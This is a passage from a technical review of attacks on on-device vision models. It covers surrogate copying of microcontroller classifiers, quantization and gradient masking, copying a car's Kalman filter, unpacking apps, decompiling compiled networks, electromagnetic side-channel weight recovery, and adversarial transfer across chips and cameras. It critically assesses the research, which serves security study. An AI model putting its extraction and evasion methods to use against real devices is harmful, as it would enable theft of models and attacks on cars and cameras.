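Huckelberry and colleagues ran Copycat CNN against real microcontrollers. Their targets, a CIFAR-10 classifier and a person detector, were 8-bit models from MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark for low-power hardware. A separate microcontroller replaced the camera and read the hard labels. The team queried each target 50,000 times, then trained surrogates based on two public networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV1, and made adversarial examples from 1,000 test images with ε = 8/255.

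The surrogates' predictions matched those of their 8-bit targets on 79% to 84% of inputs. PGD examples lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 47 points, to 38.0%, while single-step FGSM examples lowered it to 50.0%. Person-detection accuracy fell by only 10 points with PGD and 13 with FGSM.

The team estimates that all 50,000 queries would take half an hour on the fastest board, based on the average of 1,000 timed queries. This is consistent with the camera chip's maximum of 30 frames a second, at which 50,000 frames take 28 minutes. The slowest board would need 3.4 hours for CIFAR-10. Training the surrogate takes extra time, but the attacker no longer needs the device by then.

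Attacking a device directly can be faster than copying its model first. The Square attack, which needs no copy, changes square patches of an image at random and keeps each change that makes the target's answer worse. The team estimates that it would take 9 to 19 hours on the fastest board, or one to two million queries. If that covers 1,000 images, as the accuracy tests do, each image takes about a minute or less, and an attacker who wants fewer than about 25 images would finish sooner without a copy. A copy is more useful for designing a sticker, which needs testing from many distances and angles.

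### How much the queries contributed

The attacker in this experiment had an unusual advantage because the queries came from the targets' own training data. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 queries were that target's entire training set, and the person detector's queries were also drawn from its training set. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that someone attacking a doorbell could collect pictures from well-known public datasets. That works if the maker trained on those datasets. But Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, a study of attacks on the same benchmark, point out that companies keep their real models and data private, which is why MLPerf Tiny uses public substitutes.

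A more basic problem is that the CIFAR-10 experiment can't show how much of the 47-point loss came from querying the target. A model normally classifies most of its own training images correctly, so the target's answers would have been close to the labels that anyone can download with the images. An attacker could have trained a surrogate on those labels without access to the device. Huckelberry and colleagues report no comparison with such a surrogate.

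Fidelity is also inconclusive. Two models with the accuracies in the CIFAR-10 test would agree on about 71% of images even if their mistakes were unrelated. Separately trained models also tend to fail on the same difficult images, which raises the expected agreement further. Much of the observed 83.8% agreement may therefore come from both models being right.

The person detector gives better evidence of copying. The target was right on 85.6% of images and one surrogate on 72.0%, yet they agreed on 82.1%. Because there are only two classes, the models give the same answer whenever both are wrong. If all three figures come from the same images, the surrogate repeated about 85% of the target's mistakes, far more than the 28% expected by chance. Yet the adversarial examples did less damage on this task, so a surrogate can evidently learn many of a target's ordinary errors without being very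 useful for designing adversarial examples against it.

Bypassing the camera also made the model easier to copy. An owner who held pictures up to a sealed doorbell would get noisier answers, and the experiment doesn't show how many more queries they would need.

### The comparison with other attacks

Huckelberry and colleagues claim that their attack beats those that rely on confidence scores by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10. But they took the figures for those attacks from Costa and Pinto, and none of the attacks had the same limit on how much it could change an image, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Adversarial examples made with the copied model changed pixel values by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the Square attack changed them by only 0.01 and lowered the target's accuracy by 5.2 points. Another changed some values by as much as 0.22, but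 altered far fewer of them, and lowered accuracy by 19.7 points.

Two attacks that need only hard labels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than the surrogate's adversarial examples did. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the target misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. GeoDA uses labels to estimate the direction of the nearest decision boundary. The attacks left the 8-bit model with accuracies of 6.5% and 13.0%, against 38.0% for the surrogate's examples. They also changed pixels more, by up to about 0.08, and needed thousands of queries for each image. Both failed completely on person detection. They also failed on the full-precision detector, so quantization was not the reason.

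The attack also works about as well on full-precision models as on 8-bit ones, although the team describes it as specific to quantized hardware. PGD examples lowered the performance of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model by 47.3 points and that of the full-precision version by 44.6. On person detection, the drops were 10.4 and 12.1 points. The rival attacks, by contrast, do much better against full-precision models. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that using a surrogate avoids an obstacle that defeats some direct attacks on 8-bit models.

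### Whether quantization protects a model

To study that obstacle, Costa and Pinto made 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of three small classifiers, for CIFAR-10, person detection and diseases of coffee plants. Quantization barely affected accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 model scored 88.3% at 32 bits and 87.5% at 8. They then tried ten attacks, running some directly on each version and testing all ten by transferring adversarial examples made on the 32-bit version.

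The CIFAR-10 results, given as accuracy after the attack, show how much the outcome depends on the method of attack. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, AutoAttack combines four strong attacks, and ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes in the target's scores. DeepFool and AutoAttack need an exact gradient, so the researchers could not run them directly on the 8-bit model.

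| Attack | 32-bit model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, examples made on the 32-bit parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, limit per pixel | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

ZOO failed when it queried the 8-bit model because of rounding. Suppose a model accepts input values in steps of 0.004. If the attack raises a pixel by 0.001, the value will usually round to the same step, so the output doesn't change and the estimated gradient for that pixel is zero. The researchers found that 88% of the entries in the 8-bit model's estimated gradients were zero, against 70% at 32 bits. This is called gradient masking, because the model still has weaknesses but the attack can't use the estimated gradients to find them.

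The transferred examples confirm that the 8-bit model has the weaknesses. Its accuracy was 82.3% when the Square attack was run on it directly, but 29.9% when the attack's examples were made on the parent and then transferred. AutoAttack's examples were nearly as damaging to the 8-bit model as to the parent, even though they changed no pixel value by more than about 0.005 on average.

DeepFool's examples transferred badly, which the alignment rule may explain. An attack that seeks the smallest possible change stops just past the parent's boundary, so a slight shift in that boundary from rounding can put the example back on the correct side. The Boundary attack and GeoDA also look for small changes, and their examples also transferred poorly. AutoAttack uses its allowance to push the image well into the wrong class. The size of the change also reconciles the two studies. Huckelberry and colleagues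 saw almost no difference between 8-bit and full-precision targets because 8/255 is a large change compared with the rounding.

Costa and Pinto offer two further explanations that the data support less well. One is that quantization moves images farther from the decision boundary. On the coffee model, the Boundary attack needed changes 3.6 times as large at 8 bits as at 32. A more distant boundary could explain this, but the attack's search may also have stopped at a worse solution because it kept running into flat steps.

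The other is that quantization changes the gradient's direction. They converted the quantized models back to 32 bits and compared their gradients with the parent models'. The average cosine similarity was 0.00 for CIFAR-10 and person detection, and 0.99 for coffee. At a cosine of zero, adversarial examples made with a small step should almost never transfer. Yet AutoAttack examples transferred almost perfectly on all three tasks, and the 16-bit CIFAR-10 model lost accuracy under PGD at the same rate as its parent. The zeros are more likely to come from a measurement problem than from a real change in direction.

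Retraining the models to resist attack didn't stop the transfer either. Costa and Pinto tried four such methods, including adversarial training with PGD examples. For the attacks that had transferred best, the defended 8-bit models kept at most 17.2 points more accuracy than the 32-bit models used to make the examples. The training also lowered the 8-bit person detector's normal accuracy from 91.0% to 78.5%.

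Quantization therefore gives some protection against an attacker who probes the 8-bit model for small changes in its scores. It gives very little against an attacker who has the full-precision parent, or who has a good surrogate and is allowed to change the image by several rounding steps. Reading out the 8-bit weights gives an attacker most of what the parent would, because converting them back to 32 bits produces a model with usable gradients.

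### Copying a car's positioning software

The same approach works on systems that are not neural networks. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Play the Imitation Game*, copied the software that a self-driving car uses to work out its position. It was a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's next position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with satellite and laser measurements. In one dimension the correction is

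new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R).

P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the noise the designer expects in the measurement, both given as variances. Suppose the prediction is 100 metres, the measurement is 104, P is 1 and R is 3. Then K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 101. An observer who knows all three positions can calculate K and learn that the designer set R to three times P.

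The filter combines public equations with private noise settings, which fill four tables of numbers. An engineer who worked on the filter in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform, told the researchers that tuning it took a specialised team more than six months. Zhang and colleagues used known properties of the sensors to reduce the unknowns to 13, then adjusted them by gradient descent until their own filter reproduced the target's behaviour. About 25 seconds of recorded driving was enough for one copy.

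This attacker records what the car does and sends no queries, so a defence that looks for suspicious queries would not detect it. The researchers considered an attacker who taps the wires between the car's computers, one who can see only the sensor readings and the steering, throttle and brake commands, and one who follows in another car.

With access inside the car, the team's copy of a filter it had built itself stayed within 1 to 9 centimetres of the original. Its copy of Apollo's filter differed from the original by 0.37 to 1.26 metres, probably because Apollo contains extra processing that the team couldn't reproduce. Apollo's own positions are accurate to about 5 centimetres, so the copy lost most of the accuracy that made the original valuable. Two academic filters that the paper uses for comparison have errors of 1.17 and 1.91 metres. A thief who only followed the car would get a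 copy with errors of 1.26 to 3.07 metres, and so would gain little over the academic filters.

For that last result, the team added artificial noise to recordings of real drives to represent the view from behind, rather than following a car. It used only five of 31 recorded trips, because the filters did not work reliably on the others, and it never drove a car with the copied filter. The target was Apollo version 2.5, which was already well behind the latest release when the paper appeared. The reported results concern theft of a product. The researchers also tested whether a copy helps someone mislead a car with false satellite signals, but left those results out of the paper.

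### Models split between a device and the cloud

Some devices run only the first layers of a network and send the intermediate values, called features, to a server that runs the rest. An eavesdropper then gets a long list of numbers for each image instead of a single label. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) tests how much those numbers improve a surrogate.

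The features travel as one flat list, so the attacker must first work out how to arrange them in a grid. Neighbouring points in an image tend to have similar values, which creates a repeating pattern in the list. With 512 intercepted transmissions, the spacing of this pattern gave the correct grid width for every network tested. The attacker then splits the surrogate in a similar way and trains it to match both the intercepted features at its intermediate layer and the target's final answers.

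The experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to train each surrogate. In one setting, PGD examples with ε = 8/255 succeeded against the target 96% of the time with the features and 61% without them. The features helped more than the target's answers did. In an attack that combined a surrogate with up to 100 further queries per image, the success rate was 96% for a surrogate trained on features and the true labels, and 70% for one trained on the target's full confidence scores without features.

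The gain depends on where the attacker splits the surrogate. When the target's split was deep in the network and the surrogate's was near the start, using the features made the attack less effective than using none. An attacker doesn't know the target's split, but can train several surrogates on the same intercepted data and keep the one that classifies ordinary images best. In the experiments, that surrogate's adversarial examples usually transferred best too.

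All of this requires the attacker to get the features, which ordinary encryption of the connection would normally prevent. The paper suggests that hardware side channels might leak the features or the encryption key, or that the attacker might be a customer of a split service who receives the features legitimately. The experiments did not simulate either route. An attacker targeting a split model also loses one advantage they would have against an embedded model, because the provider still runs half the network and can monitor what it receives.

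### Why the results are hard to compare

The published figures can't be used to rank these methods by how much transfer they achieve per query. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by what the attacker knows. Four kinds of query image, three kinds of output, and a surrogate with the same or a different architecture make 24 possible settings. A quarter of these had no papers, and the most popular had at most 11. Only papers in the same setting are fairly comparable, since an attacker with the original training images and full scores has a much easier job than one with neither.

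Only seven of the 47 papers state whether the target started from pretrained weights. If the target and the surrogate start from the same public weights, they may resemble each other before the first query.

The papers also cover a narrow range of targets. Forty-five of them use CIFAR-10 or one of two sets of small greyscale images, one of digits and the other of clothing. None attacks a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Studies of object detectors are too scattered for the reviewers to draw general conclusions.

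Transfer is the least standardised measure. Twelve of the papers report it, and their limits on the pixel change range from 0.01 to 0.90, where 1 is the full range of pixel values. A change of 0.01 is practically invisible, while a change of 0.90 can turn a nearly black pixel nearly white. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that the choice of limit may affect the score more than the copying method does.

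## Reading the model out of the device

The owner of a device may be able to copy its model without querying it. The device keeps the weights in storage and loads them into memory when the model runs, and their values affect the current that the chip draws as it multiplies them. An attacker can try to recover the weights from the storage, the memory or the current.

The routes differ in the access they require and in how much of the model they yield.

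| Route | Access needed | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking an app or software image | A copy of the software | The complete model file, if the maker left it readable |
| Searching the memory of a running device | The ability to run and inspect software on it | A model file that the maker had encrypted |
| Decompiling | The compiled program and a processor that can run it | The architecture and the weights |
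| Measuring power use or electromagnetic signals | An opened device and recordings of the model running | The architecture, some of the weights, or hidden confidence scores |

### Taking the model file

Phone apps are the easiest target. If the developer stored the model in the app unencrypted and in a common format, an attacker can get every layer and weight by unpacking the app.

In 2019, Xu and colleagues unpacked 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models, according to *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on copying on-device models. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of the models, encrypted 19.2%, and left the rest readable.

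For a larger survey in 2021, Sun and colleagues collected apps from three stores. They found that 41% of the apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and the share of unprotected models ranged from 34% to 76% across the stores. An app has to decrypt its model before running it, so they also searched the memory of running apps. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, cite Sun and colleagues' result that 66% of the protected models were still extractable. If both percentages apply to the same set of apps, models could be extracted from about 80% of them.

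Nayan and colleagues repeated the unpacking test on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards in AndroZoo, a research archive. Many packages contained the same model, so the 16,500 models they found included only 3,000 different ones. Their tool could read 48.8% of all the copies and 33.8% of the different models, so each readable model appeared about eight times on average, and each protected model about four times.

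Many of the widely reused models probably come from public sources. An attacker gains nothing by stealing a model that anyone can download, but finding out which public model an app uses gives the attacker an exact copy on which to design adversarial inputs. One copy can also expose several products. Sun and colleagues found a single model in more than 80 apps.

An attacker who has a model file may still need to know how the app prepares the model's inputs and what each output means. DeMistify, a tool that reuses the app's code along with the model, successfully ran 82.73% of the models in its test, according to Li and colleagues. They also cite a study by Hu and colleagues that found security risks in the models inside iPhone apps.

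Nayan and colleagues had much less success with memory searches than Sun and colleagues. Nayan's team had collected 27 different encrypted models in the two file formats that the 2021 tool supports. They tried ten at random and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the inspection software, and others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account before running the model. An attacker with a suitable account would get past that second obstacle, so the failure mainly suggests that memory searches are hard to carry out on many apps at once, which matters less to someone attacking a fleet because they need only one model.

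### Rebuilding a model from a compiled program

Some makers use a compiler to turn the model into a program for one type of processor, instead of storing it as a separate file. Each layer becomes a block of machine code, and the compiler may merge layers and rearrange the weights to make the program faster. The program still contains the weights, but they aren't labeled.

A decompiler reverses this process. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and Wang, 2022) presents one called BTD, which recovers the layers, their connections and weights nearly identical to the originals. The paper also shows that the recovered models make adversarial examples easier to design. BTD handles only programs for x86 processors, the type found in most PCs, and does not support quantized models.

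NeuroDeX, the decompiler that Li and colleagues built, supports quantized models and ARM processors, which are common in phones and embedded devices. It works in four steps.

1. A general-purpose decompiler splits the program into functions and translates them into readable code.
2. A large language model reads the code of each function and identifies the type of layer.
3. NeuroDeX runs the program and records which memory addresses each function uses. Where one function reads what another has written, the two layers are connected.
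4. It reads the weights from memory and rebuilds the network in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework.

One input is enough for the third step, because every image passes through the same layers. For the programs the team timed, identifying the layers and their settings took at most about five minutes.

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 public models. For the 88 programs without quantization, the rebuilt networks were nearly identical to the originals after the team corrected a few misidentified layers, some by hand. For the eight quantized programs, the rebuilt network chose the same class as the program, out of 1,000 classes, for 72% of images on average.

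A quantized weight is an integer q that stands for a real number s × q, where s is a scale. With s = 0.01, for example, the integers 40 and −20 stand for weights of 0.4 and −0.2. The decompiler can read the integers, but the compiler may have combined the scale with other multiplications, so that only the ratio between the weights is clear. When each layer has its own scale, NeuroDeX estimates the missing factors by training on the program's outputs for 5,000 images. This gave at least 73% agreement on every model tested with per-layer scales. The lowest agreement overall, 26.4%, came from a program that used one scale for the whole network. NeuroDeX suggests that this cruder quantization blurs the boundaries between classes.

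For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the correct architecture from random weights on the same 5,000 images. It matched the program on at most 0.6% of inputs. This comparison makes decompilation look better than it should, because five images per class are far too few to train such a network from scratch, and most attackers would start from public pretrained weights.

Imperfect agreement between the rebuilt network and the device also matters less to this attacker than to one who has only a surrogate, because this attacker can run the extracted compiled program, which gives exactly the same answers as the device. The attacker can use the rebuilt network to calculate gradients and then check each altered image on the extracted program, running many copies at once on faster hardware.

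All of this assumes that the attacker already has the complete program and that the maker used a standard compiler without obfuscation. The researchers compiled the test programs themselves, so the results don't show how often the method would work on commercial products.

### How a chip's signals reveal a weight

Makers can encrypt a device's storage and block access to its memory, but the chip still has to compute with the unencrypted weights. Its transistors use energy when they switch, so its power consumption and electromagnetic field vary with the numbers it processes. Since the 1990s, researchers have used such signals to extract secret keys from smart cards.

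A neural network is exposed to the same attack because it builds up each weighted sum one step at a time:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is an input, wⱼ is its weight, and sⱼ is the running total. If the attacker knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights, they can calculate the new total for each possible value of wⱼ and count how many bits change when the chip overwrites the old total. The right value is the one whose predicted bit changes best match the measured signal over many inputs.

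If a running total starts at 0 for each input and the true weight is 3, inputs of 1, 3 and 5 give totals of 3, 9 and 15. These are 11, 1001 and 1111 in binary, so 2, 2 and 4 bits change. If the attacker guesses a weight of 5, the predicted totals are 5, 15 and 25, with 2, 4 and 3 bits changing. A signal that is weak, weak and then strong fits a weight of 3 better. Real signals are so noisy that an attacker may need millions of recordings, and a mistake in one weight spoils the predictions for later weights.

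Batina and colleagues introduced this attack on neural networks in 2019 in *CSI NN*. They measured the electromagnetic signals of two microcontrollers, the 8-bit ATmega328P and the 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. For simple fully connected networks, the attack recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights. For convolutional networks, it recovered weights but missed several layer settings. It did not recover the constants added to the weighted sums, and it failed to extract weights from the 32-bit chip.

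Microcontrollers suit this attack because they are slow and perform one operation at a time, so each multiplication appears at a separate time in the recording. The chips that process camera images in larger devices perform many operations at once.

### Recovering the architecture of a model on Google's Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues attacked one of these faster chips, Google's Edge TPU. They wanted only the architecture, including each layer's type and settings such as the number and size of its filters.

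Their method compares the electromagnetic signal of an unknown layer with signals from known layers. A layer has 5,530 possible configurations, and the attacker runs each one on the same type of chip to record its signal. The best match reveals the first layer's configuration, and the attacker then moves on to the second layer. Working one layer at a time keeps the search manageable, because guessing two layers together would involve about 31 million combinations.

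The team tested 18 models for tasks such as classifying images, detecting objects and estimating people's poses. They recovered every setting correctly for 14 of them, and the average accuracy was 99.91%. In one model, they read a layer with 965 neurons as having 963. Each layer took about three hours of computing, so the smallest model, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days and the largest, with 242, about a month.

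The attacker needs a lot of access. The team removed the fan and heat sink from a development board, ran their own models on it, and set one of its pins to signal the start of each run, but they did not need to see the model's answers. The method could not work out which earlier layers feed into a layer that joins several outputs, so the team assumed that an attacker would guess these connections correctly. They reported the vulnerability to Google.

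The 99.91% figure refers to layer settings, not to the model's answers. The paper lists the failure to extract weights among its limitations, and a network can't classify anything without weights. Yet in NC State's announcement of the work, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, co-author Aydin Aysu said that the team had recreated the working model "or a very close surrogate".

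An architecture is still useful to an attacker. Adversarial examples tend to transfer better from a surrogate trained with the same structure, and most attacks on the weights assume the architecture is known. It may also reveal which public model the maker started from.

### Recovering weights from embedded graphics processors

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extracted weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with graphics processors that developers use in robots, drones and cameras. They assume an attacker who can open the device, place a probe over the chip, and record it while it processes many known inputs. The attacker also knows the model's architecture and has an identical board to practise on.

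On the Jetson Nano, the team recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two convolutional layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with 16-bit weights. Some parameters required up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which ran an 8-bit version, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer using up to 3 million recordings, which took one day to collect.

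EfficientNet-B0 has millions of parameters, so these are small fractions of the model. Once the recordings were ready, finding one 16-bit weight took six minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take 11 years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many. The team wrote that it lacked the computing resources for a full extraction, but that a state or a well-funded company would have them.

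The 8-bit model was harder to attack in its deeper layers. The chip multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers at once and adds the results, so the attacker sees the combined effect of four weights. Four weights have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, compared with 256 possible values for one. Horvath and colleagues avoided this problem in the first layer by using a model with only one input channel. With a colour image, an attacker could set the other channels to zero. In a deeper layer, the attacker would need to find an image that makes the right neurons output zero, and they had not shown that this works in practice.

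They also filled the network with random weights instead of trained ones. When they reported the results to Nvidia, the company advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access.

BarraCUDA attacked the general-purpose part of the graphics processor. Larger networks usually run on Tensor Cores, specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) was the first to extract weights from Tensor Cores, again on a Jetson Orin Nano. Its target was a test network with two layers of 32 small filters and 8-bit weights.

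Kraken made the attack more efficient in two ways. The earlier method predicted the energy used by one of the chip's parallel threads and treated the rest as noise, whereas Kraken predicts the combined energy of a group of 32 threads. Kraken also uses several signals in each recording that depend on the same weight, which occur because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the image.

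The Kraken team also detected signals from 100 centimetres away, through glass. But that experiment, which they describe as exploratory, used a desktop graphics card running a language model. It does not show that someone standing beside a car could copy its vision model.

### Why a few layers do not add up to a model

The first layers are the easiest to recover because the attacker knows exactly what goes into them. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, whose authors include researchers from both Jetson studies, no attack known to them has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an embedded device.

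To find out why, the researchers simulated an attacker who can count the changing bits without noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to find the key of AES, a standard encryption method, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple neural network.

One reason is that a neural network discards detail as an image passes through its layers, whereas a cipher scrambles its data. The values reaching the deeper layers therefore vary less from one image to the next, and the attack relies on that variation to tell possible weights apart. Using natural images instead of random noise helped, because they produce more varied values in those layers.

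Rounding is another obstacle. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 8 and the input is 0.1, weights of 0.01 and 0.03 would add 0.001 and 0.003, which are both too small to change the stored total, so the signal is the same for either weight. An 8-bit model usually avoids this problem by adding its products as whole numbers, but its deeper layers would still receive less varied data.

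Approximate copies took much less work. Without noise, 5,000 recordings were enough to match the accuracy of an eight-layer network, and 20,000 were enough for one with 11 layers. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier that the researchers count as having 21 layers, even 200,000 were too few. The number of recordings needed depended far more on the number of layers than on the number of weights.

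A small amount of noise could raise the number of recordings needed a hundredfold. At realistic noise levels, the first layer alone required more than 10 million recordings, which is in line with the millions BarraCUDA needed on the Jetson Nano.

These estimates may be too pessimistic when a maker has adapted a public model by changing only some of its weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that the attacker then has to recover only the changed weights. If the maker left the early layers unchanged, the attacker can calculate what enters the later layers without extracting anything. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* notes that the Kraken attack assumes the attacker knows the preceding weights. That assumption is strong for a model trained from scratch but reasonable for a lightly adapted public model.

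### Recovering hidden confidence scores

A device that reports only a hard label still calculates scores internally, and an attacker can try to measure those scores instead of the weights. In 2023, researchers recovered the scores of an embedded network by recording the chip's electromagnetic signals while it processed an image. They used the scores to estimate gradients and make adversarial examples without knowing the network's architecture.

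This attack lets an attacker read the model's confidence from a hard-label device, but it does not recover the weights or produce a copy of the model, and every query requires a physical measurement. On an 8-bit model, rounding could also spoil the gradient estimates, as it did for ZOO in Costa and Pinto's tests.

### What is known about vehicle computers

The app surveys are weak evidence about cars, and the 41% figure for unprotected apps can't serve as an estimate for vehicles. The surveys cover software that anyone can download, mostly in file formats that the researchers' tools recognise. A car maker doesn't have to offer its driving software in a public store, and may use its own chips and compilers. The surveys also give a trivial image filter the same weight as a valuable face-recognition model, and developers have little reason to protect a model they got for free. Cars aren't necessarily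 safer, though, because an owner can work on one for years or buy its computer from a scrapyard.

The hardware experiments come closer to deployed devices, since robots and drones also use embedded graphics processors. But the researchers worked on development boards, where they chose the networks and could run them as often as they liked. A finished product may run several programs at once, offer no convenient way to supply inputs, and give no signal when the model starts.

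Published attack software also tends to work only under narrow conditions. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of DeepSniffer, which infers a model's architecture from memory traffic, but it failed on the models they had collected from apps because the log files were incompatible. They could not run DeepSteal, which recovers weights by causing memory errors, on those models because it supports only four outdated architectures. These failures were due more to the limits of the research code than to the security of the models.

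In at least one documented case, researchers have extracted data from a production driving computer. In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. With physical access to the hardware, they gained full administrator rights and could extract program code, user data and cryptographic keys, including one unique to the unit.

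Administrator rights would normally also give access to the model files, because the computer has to load them to drive the car. An attacker with these rights would not need to measure signals or train a surrogate, though they might still have to work out a proprietary file format. The Berlin team's presentation covered the security of the computer and its stored data, but did not test whether adversarial examples made on an extracted driving model would work on other cars.

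## Experiments on transfer between devices

An attacker who has copied a model still needs the inputs designed on the copy to cause errors on other devices. Whether they do depends on what those devices run, and research papers use the word "transfer" for three different cases:

1. The other device runs an identical copy of the model, as two cars of the same product line usually do.
2. The other device runs a related version, such as the same model after an update, or a model that another developer built from the same public base.
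3. The other device runs an unrelated model that a different developer trained for the same task.

In any of these cases, the other device may also have a different processor or camera. A different processor matters very little, but a different camera can stop most attacks even when the models are identical.

### Identical models on different chips

Moving a model to a small device usually means converting its file and running it on another kind of chip, and either step could change its answers. Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing TinyML Security*, tested this with two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for hand gestures. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary computer with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack. Then they put the digit classifier on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and the gesture classifier on an ESP32, a microcontroller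 with 520 kilobytes of memory.

The attacks worked equally well on the computer and on the boards. At ε = 0.31, they changed 67.9% of the digit classifier's answers on both. At ε = 0.9, the gesture classifier misclassified 95.76% of its inputs on both.

Those are very large changes. An ε of 0.31 is about ten times the common setting of 8/255, and at 0.03 the attack on the Raspberry Pi succeeded only 4.3% of the time. Shah and colleagues also trained surrogates by querying the two classifiers, but they made the adversarial examples on the target models themselves. The experiment therefore tests transfer between machines, but not from a surrogate to its target.

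Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, looked for differences between processors by sending the same ordinary image files to five phones with different chips, all running the same classifier. The phones disagreed on 0.64% of the images. The team traced this to the software that opens JPEG files, which produced slightly different pixel values on two of the phones. The disagreements disappeared with PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly.

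Neither study isolates the effect of the compiler. Shah and colleagues' file conversion comes closest, and it left the accuracy of both classifiers unchanged.

### When the attacker has a copy of the defence

If identical models give identical answers, an attacker who owns one device can also test attacks against its defences. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang and colleagues describe a cross-node attack, where a node is any device that runs the shared model. The attacker unpacks an app on one phone, recovers the model and its defences, and designs adversarial examples with full knowledge of both. The attacker then uses the examples against other people's phones without access to those phones.

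In a preliminary experiment on a simple fully connected network, Zhang and colleagues compared three defences. All three gave some protection in what the team calls the single-node setting, where the attacker doesn't know how the defence works. Researchers usually test defences in this setting. When the attacker had a copy of the defended model, only retraining the model with different settings still helped, because the devices then no longer ran identical models.

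In the team's main experiments, adversarial training stopped 0% of cross-node attacks. A network with randomised layers, which can give different answers to the same input, stopped at most 5.19% of them.

Adversarial training normally makes successful examples harder to find, so a result of exactly 0% suggests that the team counted only examples that had already worked on the attacker's copy. Such examples are bound to work on an identical model. Adversarial training may still make the first one harder to find, but it can't stop that example from working on other devices that run the same model.

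An attacker can also get past randomised layers by trying again. With five attempts per example, the protection fell to 1.23%, and with ten, to 0.78%. If each attempt had an independent 5.19% chance of failing, the chance of five failures in a row would be less than one in a million. The remaining protection must therefore come from a few examples that fail almost every time, while the rest succeed quickly.

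Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on models and don't describe any on separate physical devices, so their figures don't include the effect of the camera in each victim device.

### What the camera changes

Two cameras pointed at the same object produce different pixel values. Each has its own lens, sensor and image signal processor, which turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture by reconstructing colours, reducing noise and adjusting contrast. Many devices then compress the picture.

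Cidon and colleagues measured the combined effect on ordinary images. They mounted five different phones in front of a screen in a darkened room, photographed the same pictures with each, and gave all the photos to one classifier. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, the classifier was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on at least one other's.

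The team then varied one stage at a time. Saving the same raw photos in four file formats produced conflicting answers for 9.7% of them. Processing the raw photos with two different photo-editing programs, which stood in for two image processors, produced conflicts for 14.1%. Answers also varied on a single phone, where two photos of a water bottle, taken about a second apart without touching the phone, received the labels "bubble" and "water bottle".

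In most of the conflicting cases, the classifier had low confidence, so a small difference was enough to change its prediction. Adversarial examples that barely cross the decision boundary are probably as fragile here as they were under quantization.

In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) tested whether adversarial examples transfer between image processors. They put the same classifier behind four processors: two hardware chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali-C71, and two simple software versions. One software version only reconstructed the colours, and the other also applied a smoothing filter. For each processor, they altered the sensor's raw readings so that the classifier would choose a particular wrong class, then sent the same altered readings through the other three.

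| Attack designed for | Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | Software with filter | Software without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Software with filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Software without filter | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

An attack counted as a success on the processor it was designed for only if the classifier chose the intended wrong class, but any wrong class counted on the other processors. Even by this easier test, only about a third of the attacks transferred from one hardware chip to the other. Transfer can also work better in one direction, as it did between the two software versions. Attacks designed for the version with the filter nearly always worked without it, but most attacks designed without the filter failed once it was added, probably because it smoothed away part of the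 perturbation.

Phan and colleagues also designed attacks to work on one device but not others. An attack meant to fool only the Mali-C71 succeeded 93.8% of the time on that chip, 4.8% on the Myriad 2, and never on the software versions. They did the same with two lenses in front of identical chips, and reached 90% success on the chosen lens and less than 10% on the other. Because the attacks were designed to fail on the other devices, these low rates don't measure how much an ordinary attack's success rate would fall when the lens changes.

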